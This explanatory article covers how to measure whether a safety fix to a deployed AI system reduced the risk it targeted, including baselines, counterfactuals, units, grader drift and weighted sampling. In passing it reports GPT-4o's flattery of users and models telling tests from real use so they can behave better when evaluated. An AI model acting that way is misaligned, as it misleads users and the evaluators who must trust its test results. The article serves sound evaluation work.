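# Measuring whether a safety fix to a deployed AI system reduced the risk it was meant to reduce

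## What it means for a safety fix to have worked

A mitigation, or fix, is a change that a developer makes to a deployed AI system, or to who may use it and how, to reduce a risk that has come to light. The risk may have been exposed by a news story, a user's complaint, or the developer's own monitoring. Measuring whether the fix reduced the risk is much like measuring whether a vaccine or a redesigned road junction worked.

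In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot that people ask about medicines, among many other things. In March the company draws a random sample of conversations about taking two medicines together. A grader (the person, classifier or language model that labels each sampled item) finds that the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1 in 2,000 of them. Users hold about 4 million such conversations a month, so this rate implies about 2,000 dangerous answers a month. In April the company retrains the model. In May it samples again and finds a rate of 1 in 5,000, or about 800 dangerous answers a month.

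The figure of 1 in 2,000 is a prevalence, the share of a stated unit (here, conversations about combining medicines) in which the unwanted behaviour occurs in a stated period. It can also serve as the baseline, the prevalence before the fix, if the company uses the same method both times. The method can easily change, though, and an effective fix can then look like a failure. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07% a quarter earlier. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

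In the invented case the method stayed the same and prevalence fell by 60%. Whether the retraining made anyone safer is still open.

### Kinds of fix

Retraining changes the model itself, usually by giving it examples of the responses the developer wants or by rewarding such responses. It can cover many phrasings of a request at once, but users can sometimes get round it by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses this weakness at some length.

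A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

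Filters can work without changing the model. An input filter checks the user's request, an output filter checks the answer, and either can block what it catches. Account bans shut out particular users. Other limits switch off a feature for everyone or withhold it from some people. For example, OpenAI (2025) directs users it identifies as under 18 to a more protected version of ChatGPT. Warnings and referrals give the user information, such as a crisis line number, and leave the decision to them.

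Developers often release several safety fixes together. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a retrained default model, wider access to crisis hotlines, the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminders to take breaks. If bad outcomes fall after such a release, the fall can be attributed only to the fixes as a group, because nobody can tell from the total which of them caused it.

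Most fixes also produce an activity measure, which counts what the developer did, such as banning accounts or blocking requests. An outcome measure tracks how often the unwanted behaviour or harm still occurs, and either measure can change without the other. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The later edition of the same page, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Misuse may have risen sharply, detection may have improved while misuse held steady, or Claude may have had far more users. The basis of the count may also have changed, since the 2025 page mentions only violations of the Usage Policy and the 2026 page adds the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The ban counts therefore don't show how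 common misuse was in either year.

Facebook had the same difficulty with hate speech. Its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them, had passed 97% by October 2021. That rate leaves out posts that neither the company nor users caught. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric because it includes the violating posts that the company missed and people saw.

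### Four claims that need different evidence

A company that announces a successful fix may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | In the medicines example |
|---|---|---|
| The fix is in place | Version and configuration records for every product and region that uses the model | All 4 million monthly conversations now go to the retrained model |
| The system behaves differently when tested | The same test questions, put to the old version and the new one | The retrained model gives dangerous answers to fewer of 500 hard questions |
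| The behaviour occurs less often in real use | Prevalence in sampled real conversations, before and after | 1 in 5,000 in May, against 1 in 2,000 in March |
| Fewer people come to harm | Data about people, such as injuries or calls to poison centres | Fewer users fall ill after following the chatbot's advice |

Many reported problems never get as far as the first claim. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to an observable response or corrective action. Developers may fix some of the others without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check those fixes.

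A fix can be in place and have no effect. A filter's threshold may be so high that it hardly ever fires, or one round of training may cancel the gains of another. Something like the second case happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, the training score that had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

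Tests can show a change only if someone runs them on both the old and new versions. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that companies and outside evaluators often assess a model either before or after its mitigations, and rarely both. Suppose the retrained chatbot answers 475 of the 500 hard questions safely. A reader can't tell whether the retraining helped without knowing whether the old version answered 300 or 480 of them safely.

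Tests predict behaviour in real use less reliably than they appear to. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well OpenAI could predict, before releasing a model, whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. One method used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was replay, which feeds stored conversations to the new model and examines its answers. Where the two methods could be compared and the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replay did so 92% of the time. The study compared successive models and did not isolate single fixes, but a retrained model is a new model, so the same caution applies to fixes made by retraining.

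A model that can tell tests from real conversations may behave better on the tests than it does with users. When Williams and colleagues asked a language model to sort GPT-5.2's work on tests from its real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the items from every group of conventional tests and about 5% of the real conversations. Tests can also miss the relevant behaviour. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but no deployment test tracked flattery.

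When OpenAI reported on its mental-health changes, it gave results on deliberately hard test conversations separately from estimates for real traffic, and warned that error rates on the tests do not represent average use. It reported no figure for harm to people.

That last claim needs evidence of its own. Prevalence is a share, so the total number of dangerous answers also depends on how much people use the system. If the chatbot's conversations about medicines tripled to 12 million a month, a rate of 1 in 5,000 would produce 2,400 dangerous answers, more than before the fix. Evaluators therefore need to decide which unit to count per before the fix goes out. Users may also ignore bad advice, or get the same advice from another chatbot once the first one refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the broader point that even where safeguards reduce a narrowly defined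 harm, new risks can emerge from the way AI systems interact with the institutions around them.

Public records of harm cannot easily show whether a fix worked. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the system, and how often use leads to harm. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by users in the United States. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, three of which concerned safety tests. The estimated number of conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, largely because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users. Even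 if a fix had halved the real harm in 2025, these figures might not have shown it.

### Frequency and severity

The EU's AI Act defines risk, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a chatbot that can go wrong in several ways, one simple way to combine them is to multiply and add:

expected harm per conversation = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

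Here p₁ is the probability that a conversation contains the first kind of bad answer, s₁ is the average harm from such an answer, and so on for the other kinds.

If 1,900 of the 2,000 dangerous answers in March could cause a day's illness and the other 100 could kill, and a potentially fatal answer counts as 100 times as bad as a mild one, the expected harm in March is 1,900 + 10,000 = 11,900. In May there are 800 dangerous answers, but the retraining has removed only mild ones, so all 100 potentially fatal ones remain and the expected harm is 700 + 10,000 = 10,700. The count has fallen by 60%, but the expected harm has fallen by only about 10%. If the number of potentially fatal answers had risen to 120, expected harm would have increased even though the count would still have fallen by 60%.

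This pattern is plausible because developers build training examples and filters largely from cases they have already seen, which tend to be common and plainly worded. The remaining failures may come from unusual situations or from people determined to get an answer. Mengesha and colleagues call a related pattern "Concentrating", in which fewer people face a hazard but those who do fare worse. They recommend targeted protection for that group and investigating why the harm is intensifying.

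The factor of 100 is a judgement, and another analyst might choose 10 or 1,000. If a developer publishes a separate prevalence for each level of severity, readers can choose their own factor.

### What would have happened anyway

Dangerous answers fell from 2,000 in March to 800 in May, but the effect of the retraining is the difference between those 800 and the number there would have been in May if the company had done nothing. Nobody can observe that second number, which is called the counterfactual.

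Suppose that a viral video in March had sent people to the chatbot with questions about an unusually risky pair of medicines, and that interest had faded by May. Without any retraining, the number of dangerous answers would have slipped to 1,600. The fall of 1,200 then splits in two:

before − after = (before − counterfactual) + (counterfactual − after)

1,200 = 400 + 800

Only the 800 is due to the fix. The video is a confounder, something other than the fix that changed at about the same time and could explain the result. Confounders can also hide a success. If a new feature would have doubled the dangerous answers to 4,000 without the fix, and the company still counted 2,000 in May, the fix would have prevented half the harm. Subtracting the count after the fix from the count before it would still give zero.

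Rates do drift like this in practice. Across the kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in ChatGPT, rates typically varied more within the life of a single model than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes between models exceeded the largest within one. They caution that OpenAI was also adjusting system prompts and other settings during those periods, which is a reason to distrust a plain before-and-after comparison. Timing can bias the comparison further, because companies tend to act when a problem is most visible, and a rate that has just peaked will often fall without any fix. Estimating what would have happened without the fix takes a deliberate design, such as temporarily withholding it from a random group of users.

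The Frontier Model Forum describes a different comparison, in which developers model how much their safeguards reduce risk relative to an "unmitigated baseline", a system without the safeguards. This is useful for judging all the protections together. The right comparison for judging one new filter is the system without that filter but with every other protection still running.

### What the fix costs

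A judgement on a fix has to include what users lost, because a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would give no dangerous answers about them. Suppose the retrained model now refuses 1 in 100 harmless questions that it used to answer. Over 4 million conversations a month, that is about 40,000 needless refusals, or 50 for each of the 800 dangerous answers that the retraining prevented. Many people would accept that trade-off if the dangerous answers could kill someone, but they might not if the harm were a day's illness. Some of the people refused may also have needed to know that two medicines were unsafe together.

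Filters that catch more also tend to block more harmless requests and slow the system down, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Human review of flagged conversations exposes private material to strangers. Developers sometimes check for these side effects. OpenAI, for example, tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time. It reported in May 2026 that everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without them, and that users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but needless refusals are most likely in harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones, and an average over everyday chats could easily miss them.

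Successful appeals give a partial count of wrongly banned users, since they leave out those who never appealed. Anthropic received 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025 and overturned about 1,000 bans. A year later it counted 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so reversals rose from about 3% of appeals to about 11%.

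## Choosing what to count before the fix goes out

A team that decides how to judge the results after seeing them can nearly always find a measure that improved. The company with the medicines chatbot could count dangerous answers, the conversations that contained them or the people who received them, and it could start its baseline in a bad month or an ordinary one. To prevent this, it can write down seven decisions before it releases the retrained model, in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

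| Decision | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Definition | The chatbot recommends, or fails to warn against, a combination that a named drug reference lists as dangerous |
| Unit | One conversation |
| Denominator | All conversations in which a user asks about taking medicines together |
| Baseline period | The last four full weeks before the release |
| Grader | A named version of a language model with a fixed prompt, checked against pharmacists' labels |
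| Success | A fall of at least 50%, with no rise in potentially fatal answers |
| Failure | A fall of less than 20%, or a rise in potentially fatal answers |

### The definition

A definition has to settle borderline cases, such as an answer that mentions the danger only in its last line. For its mental-health work, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and desirable answers. The clinicians who rated individual answers still agreed only 71–77% of the time, so a company that used one panel before a fix and another after it could mistake a change of raters for a change in the chatbot.

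Tests can also count as violations behaviour that the policy allows. In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for *GPT-5.5*, a 2026 model, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. A company can reasonably exclude such requests from the count if it also excludes them from the baseline.

### The unit and the denominator

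The unit is the thing the company counts, and the denominator is the total number of those units. Suppose that users of the medicines chatbot can publish its answers on a public page. The retraining teaches the chatbot to ask about doses and other illnesses first, which doubles the length of conversations. A redesign of the app in the same month doubles the number of conversations, while the number of users stays at 400,000. These are invented figures for one week before the release and one week after it:

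| Unit | Dangerous cases before | Dangerous cases after | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot message | 1,000 of 5 million | 1,000 of 20 million | Down 75% |
| Conversation | 500 of 1 million | 500 of 2 million | Down 50% |
| Weekly user | 400 of 400,000 | 400 of 400,000 | None |
| View of a published answer | 1,000 of 2 million | 2,000 of 2 million | Up 100% |

Every row is correct. The rate per message fell the most because the new questions about doses added millions of harmless messages. A conversation is now half as likely to include dangerous advice, but each user has twice as many conversations, so a user's chance of getting dangerous advice in a given week has not changed. The rate per view doubled because one dangerous answer became popular on the public page.

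If use had doubled because 400,000 new people arrived, the same 400 cases would have meant half the rate per user, so the company should publish the count next to the rate.

The best unit depends on how the harm comes about. A conversation suits advice that someone might act on at once. Emotional dependence builds up in a person over weeks, so there the user is the better unit. For images and posts that other people see, views matter most. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day:

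prevalence = (C₁Y₁ + C₂Y₂ + …) / (C₁ + C₂ + …)

C₁ is the number of views the first item received that day, and Y₁ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. One bad post with 10,000 views therefore weighs as much as 10,000 bad posts with one view each. The formula gives the same result whether 10,000 people each saw one bad post or 100 people each saw a hundred. To separate these cases, Dobi and colleagues propose "user reach", the share of a day's users who saw at least one violating item, but leave its full development to later work.

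Published figures depend heavily on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure, 0.15% of weekly users, covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure, 0.05% of messages, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

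A denominator can be too broad. If the medicines company divided the number of dangerous medical answers by all the chatbot's conversations, a surge of questions about recipes would lower the rate without making the medical advice any safer.

### The baseline period

The baseline should cover whole weeks, because people use chatbots differently at weekends. It should also leave out any weeks when the problem was in the news, since some users will have been copying the misuse and others testing for it.

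Readers need to know which version of the system the baseline describes. In OpenAI's mental-health announcement, the estimated 65% fall in undesired responses in real traffic is measured against the GPT-5 version released on 15 August 2025. Clinicians who rated answers to hard mental-health conversations found a 39% fall, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. Because the baselines differ, readers can't infer much from the gap between the two figures about whether clinicians judged more harshly.

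### Why bans, blocks and reports mislead

Activity measures are tempting because the company already has them. The number of requests that a filter blocks depends on the filter as well as on the users:

blocked requests = (harmful requests × sensitivity) + (harmless requests × false positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks by mistake. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a week and the filter catches 30% of them, it blocks 3,000, not counting false positives. If a better filter catches 60% and misuse halves, the number blocked is still 3,000. If a software fault instead cuts sensitivity to 3% while misuse stays the same, blocks drop to 300, which would look like a 90% improvement on a chart of blocked requests.

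As with Anthropic's account bans, the total number of reports of child sexual abuse material cannot alone show how much of a rise came from more abuse. US companies must send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The size of the rise also depends on what is counted. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, reports grew about 79-fold, but the pieces of content in them grew only about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559.

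NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI across all companies. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had been scanning training data, and contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Only about 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Changes in the law can also change the number of reports. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it.

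User reports are no better a measure of success. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence on Pinterest and confirmed user reports, and they point out that some people do not report content they went looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime is even less likely to report a helpful answer.

Activity counts are still worth keeping, because a sudden drop in blocked requests may be the first sign that a filter has stopped working.

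### Keeping the grader apart from the fix

Suppose the medicines company adds an output filter that catches 800 of every 1,000 dangerous answers, and the other 200 reach users. The company then tests the filter by running it again over the answers users received. It finds no dangerous ones, because the filter already failed to recognise those 200. The company therefore measures a success rate of 100% when the real rate is 80%. A different grader trained on the same examples would probably miss some of the same answers.

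Pinterest avoids this by using different models for the two jobs. Its enforcement models produce risk scores, which the measurement team uses only to decide which items to sample more heavily. The team then corrects for the uneven sampling. A separate language model labels the sampled items, and its labels never lead to action against a post or a user. Pinterest can therefore make its enforcement stricter or looser without changing how it measures prevalence.

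A measurement can also be circular if the same criteria were used to train the model. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. If a taxonomy omitted some harmful kind of answer, neither the training nor the measurement would cover it. The clinicians' ratings were a partial check, but the raters came from a group of more than 170 clinicians, some of whom had also written ideal answers for the project.

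Test questions need the same care. For its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI created new test sets on mental health and emotional reliance at the time of the launch, and used language models to grade both the August and October versions. Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison fair in one respect. The comparison is more convincing if the company also settles the questions before it sees how the new version answers them.

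### When the definition or grader changes midway

Better-trained reviewers can make a problem look worse, as Meta's rising figure for nudity on Instagram showed. A language model used as a grader can change more abruptly, sometimes because its supplier has updated it without notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a grader can change the ranking of items as well as how strictly they are scored, and no single correction to the old scores can fix a changed ranking.

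*Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of "anchor" items that people have already labelled. At regular intervals, the current grader scores one of them, drawn at random, alongside the new material. Because the anchors stay the same, a shift in their scores means the grader has changed. If only the chatbot gets worse, only the scores of new conversations change.

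When a new grader changes the scores, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends adjusting them if they have all moved together, and rescoring the old items if their ranking has changed. If the new grader's scores no longer separate good items from bad, the evaluator should withhold the comparison.

Rescoring an old sample with a new grader makes the counts before and after a fix comparable. For example, in March the old grader finds 100 dangerous conversations in a random sample of 200,000. The company then changes graders, and in May the new one finds 80 in a sample of the same size, an apparent fall of 20%. When the company runs the new grader over the stored March sample, it finds 160. With the new grader used for both months, the fall is from 160 to 80, or 50%.

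This is possible only if the company kept the whole March sample. If it stored only the 100 conversations the old grader flagged, the new grader cannot find the ones the old grader missed. The company also needs to record what produced each label. Pinterest stores the versions of the policy, prompt and model with every day's labels, and periodically relabels old samples. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes stamping each scored interaction with the version of the policy in force at the time.

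If privacy rules require a company to delete old conversations, it can run the old and new graders on the same new samples for a few weeks and mark a break in the published series. The overlap gives a rough conversion between the two graders, but a conversion learned after the fix may not hold for conversations from before it, when the common failures were different. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its taxonomies and tools are still changing.

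### How large a change counts

The threshold for success should be large enough to matter and to detect. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, and can usually detect changes of 5–6.5% from one week to the next. Dobi and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the smallest detectable change between two weeks is about 0.76 times the margin of error of a single day's estimate. If that margin is 20% of the baseline, a company can expect to detect changes of about 15% or more, so a target of 10% would be too small to detect reliably. They treat the rule as a best case because real figures also drift from day to day for reasons unrelated to sampling.

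A company that defines only success can describe any smaller fall as progress, so it needs a threshold for failure as well. In the medicines example, a fall of between 20% and 50% counts as neither success nor failure, and the plan should specify what happens then, such as four more weeks of measurement followed by a second fix.

### The precedent in drug regulation

Drug regulators have for years had to judge whether warnings, leaflets and prescribing limits work. The 2017 revision of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* distinguished process indicators from outcome indicators. Process indicators track whether a measure was carried out as planned and changed behaviour, while outcome indicators track the level of risk. Process indicators were to "complement but not replace" outcome indicators, except in rare cases where measuring outcomes was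 not feasible.

The current revision, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024), uses three groups instead: whether the information reached people and they understood it, whether they acted on it, and whether patients' health improved. The agency wants companies to set indicators of success in advance, with thresholds based on earlier data where feasible. It suggests a first evaluation within 12–24 months and warns of unintended results, such as patients switching to a drug that is less safe for them.

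A Danish study shows why it helps to measure whether a fix reached people as well as what resulted. Intravenous fluids with too little salt can cause brain damage, so in 2020 the authorities sent a pocket guide to every emergency department in Denmark. Sindahl, Overgaard-Steensen and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a Treatment Guide on Intravenous Fluids*, decided beforehand that at least 80% of doctors should have received and read the guide, and that no more than 10% should choose a risky fluid in any of four test cases. Risky choices across the four cases fell from 20.1% to 17.0%, though two of the cases exceeded the 10% limit. The researchers concluded that the guide was unlikely to have caused the fall, because only 21.5% of the doctors who answered the question had received it. Without that figure, the fall might have been taken for a modest success.

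The results for valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that can seriously harm unborn children, were harder to interpret. In 2014 European regulators advised doctors not to prescribe it to women who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed, and told women who needed it to use effective contraception. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate* (Toussi, Shlaen and colleagues, 2020) compared prescriptions in five countries before and after this advice. The main baseline ended when regulators announced their review, and the main follow-up period began six months after doctors received the new materials, so the comparison excluded the transition.

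The researchers had defined success as a rise in the share of new valproate prescriptions that followed treatment with another drug. That share rose in Sweden and the UK, stayed level in Germany and Spain, and fell in France from 48.7% to 40.6%. They concluded that the measures had "limited effectiveness" on this outcome. Their definition set no minimum size for the rise, so Sweden's increase from 81.1% to 84.5% counted as a success even if it made little difference to patients.

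The pregnancy results depended on the denominator. Among women in Sweden who took valproate, the share of recorded pregnancies exposed to the drug rose from 44.5% to 55.0%. Yet exposed pregnancies fell from 9.5 to 8.0 for every 1,000 women followed for a year, because pregnancies overall had become rarer. If the warning led more women to use contraception, as intended, it reduced total pregnancies, the denominator of the first figure, and made an improvement look like a failure. A chatbot fix that put people off asking about medicines could have the same effect on a rate per conversation.

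Regulators added stricter measures in 2018. Oliveri, Hansen and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Awareness and Adherence of the Valproate Pregnancy Prevention Program*, that 95% of the Danish prescribers they surveyed and 82% of patients knew of the danger to unborn children. These figures measure knowledge. Finding out whether fewer pregnancies were exposed to valproate would again require prescription and birth records.

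## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Once the medicines company has settled its definition, unit and grader, it needs a prevalence figure for each period. The simplest method is a uniform sample, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 47 of 47,000 sampled conversations contain dangerous advice, so the estimate is 0.1%. Another draw would have given a slightly different count, so the estimate needs an interval. With n conversations and a measured share p, the usual 95% interval is

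p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here runs from about 0.07% to 0.13%.

### How large a uniform sample has to be

To compare two periods, the company needs enough conversations in each to tell a real fall from luck:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after the fix. The 1.96 allows at most a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, n is about 47,000 conversations in each period. The 94,000 conversations across both periods would include only about 70 dangerous ones.

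The number of messages needed rises quickly as the behaviour gets rarer or the effect smaller. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 470,000 messages in each period. Detecting a fall of a fifth, from 0.1% to 0.08%, takes about 350,000.

Detecting a reduction is also easier than measuring its size. If the company counts 47 dangerous conversations before the fix and 24 after it, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 17% to 69%. That range includes values below the plan's 20% threshold for failure and above its 50% threshold for success.

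The formula assumes that the company compares the two periods once. Repeating the test whenever new labels arrive makes it more likely that random variation will be mistaken for a change. *Who Drifted* applied a common test repeatedly to data streams in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them. A company that wants to monitor the figure continuously needs an "anytime-valid" method, whose error rate holds however often the company checks.

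### When the sample contains no cases

If the sample contains no dangerous conversations, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the company has proved the rate to be zero. It is better to calculate how high the true rate could be before a sample with no cases would be surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. For samples of more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three.

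Finding no instances of the behaviour in 3,000 conversations is therefore consistent with a rate of 0.1%, the rate before the fix. The company would need 6,000 conversations without the behaviour to lower the limit to 0.05%, and 3 million to lower it to one in a million.

The rule gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the true rate. Drug regulators use it to assign a frequency to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is.

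*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that, when applying the rule of three, finding no cases in a sample also means little if the detection method was poor. If a grader catches only 20% of cases, the upper limit becomes 3/(0.2 × n), so 3,000 conversations without a flag are compatible with a true rate of 0.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined language-model graders in a commercial system, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked what the grader misses.

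### Sampling risky items more heavily

When a behaviour is rare, nearly all the conversations labelled in a uniform sample are harmless. Suppose a company has 1 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and a model that scores each conversation for risk. The model rates 50,000 conversations as high-risk, including 800 of the dangerous ones. The other 200 are among the remaining 950,000.

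A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 10 dangerous ones. If the company instead draws 5,000 from the high-risk group and 5,000 from the rest, it can expect to find about 80 dangerous conversations in the first sample and one in the second. To correct for oversampling the high-risk group, it counts each dangerous conversation from that group as 10 and each one from the rest as 190. The estimated total is (80 × 10) + (1 × 190) = 990, or 0.099% of all conversations. The interval is about a third narrower than the uniform sample's, for the same number of labels.

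Pinterest's system does this with a continuous score instead of two groups. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight C × (s + ε), where C is again its views that day, s is its risk score, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. An item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The item's weight divided by the sum of all the weights is p, its chance of selection at each draw. The prevalence estimate is then

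(C₁Y₁/p₁ + C₂Y₂/p₂ + …) / (C₁/p₁ + C₂/p₂ + …)

where the sums cover only the sampled items, and Y is again 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a ratio estimator because it estimates both the violating views and the total views from the same sample. Ignoring the tiny ε, an item with twice the risk score is twice as likely, view for view, to enter the sample, and each of its appearances counts half as much.

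Pinterest also tracks the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative:

(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …), where a = C/p

In the medicines example, the measure is about 5,500 for the 10,000 conversations sampled, even though the estimate is more precise than one from a uniform sample. The measure does not reflect the benefit of finding 81 dangerous conversations instead of 10, which is why Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations found.

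Sampling high-risk items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-risk items in the sample then each represented a very large number of others.

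The risk score should not serve as the label, because that would bias the estimate. If the medicines company counted every high-risk conversation as dangerous, it would report a prevalence of 5%, fifty times the true rate. If it then raised the threshold so that only 25,000 conversations counted as high-risk, the reported prevalence would halve even though the answers had not changed. When the score only guides the sampling, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the score's quality, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

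After more than a year of daily use at Pinterest, the method's samples contained 6 to 11 times the share of violations that sampling by views alone would find. Labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

One sample can also give separate estimates for countries, topics or parts of the product, which matters when a problem is confined to one of them. In the simulations in *Who Drifted*, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline within a single topic, but one that tracked topics separately detected it.

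### What grader errors do to a rare behaviour

These calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes. In practice,

measured rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose the grader catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, it flags 90 of those and about 100 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 0.19%. If a fix then halves the true rate to 0.05%, the grader flags 45 dangerous conversations and still flags about 100 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 0.145%. The measured rate has fallen by only 24%, which would count as inconclusive under the company's plan. Detecting this smaller fall would also take about 130,000 conversations in each period instead of 47,000.

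Nearly all of this distortion comes from the false positives. Without them, a grader that missed 10% of cases both before and after the fix would understate both rates by a tenth and still show a fall of 50%.

Rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns the measured 0.19% and 0.145% back into 0.1% and 0.05%, but only if the error rates are right. In the table below, the first row is the baseline and the other rows are possible results after the fix. Sensitivity stays at 90%, and the last column assumes in every row that the false positive rate is still 0.10%.

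| True rate | Actual false positive rate | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (baseline) | 0.10% | 0.190% | 0.100% |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.145% | 0.050% |
| 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.140% | 0.044% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.195% | 0.106% |

In the third row, the corrected figures show a 56% fall even though the fix did nothing, because the grader became slightly less prone to false alarms. In the last row, the fix halved the rate of the behaviour, but the corrected figures show a small rise. Each error comes from a change in how the grader treats one harmless conversation in 2,000.

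Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the medicines example, the false positive rate is more than half of measured prevalence. Because false positives push the figure up, Dobi and colleagues distrust sudden rises until experts have rechecked the items that most influence the estimate. A company judging its own fix should be just as suspicious of a sudden fall, because a drop in false positives would make the fix look successful.

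### Measuring the grader's mistakes

To estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate, the company has people label a validation sample and compares their labels with the grader's. It must draw the sample from the same traffic, with a known chance of selecting each conversation. A set of textbook examples would make the grader look better than it is. If the company samples some conversations more heavily, it must reweight the validation results too.

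Rarity makes this expensive. A random validation sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 20 dangerous ones and about 20 false positives, so both error rates rest on very few cases. Their uncertainty enters the final interval through the variance, the square of the standard error:

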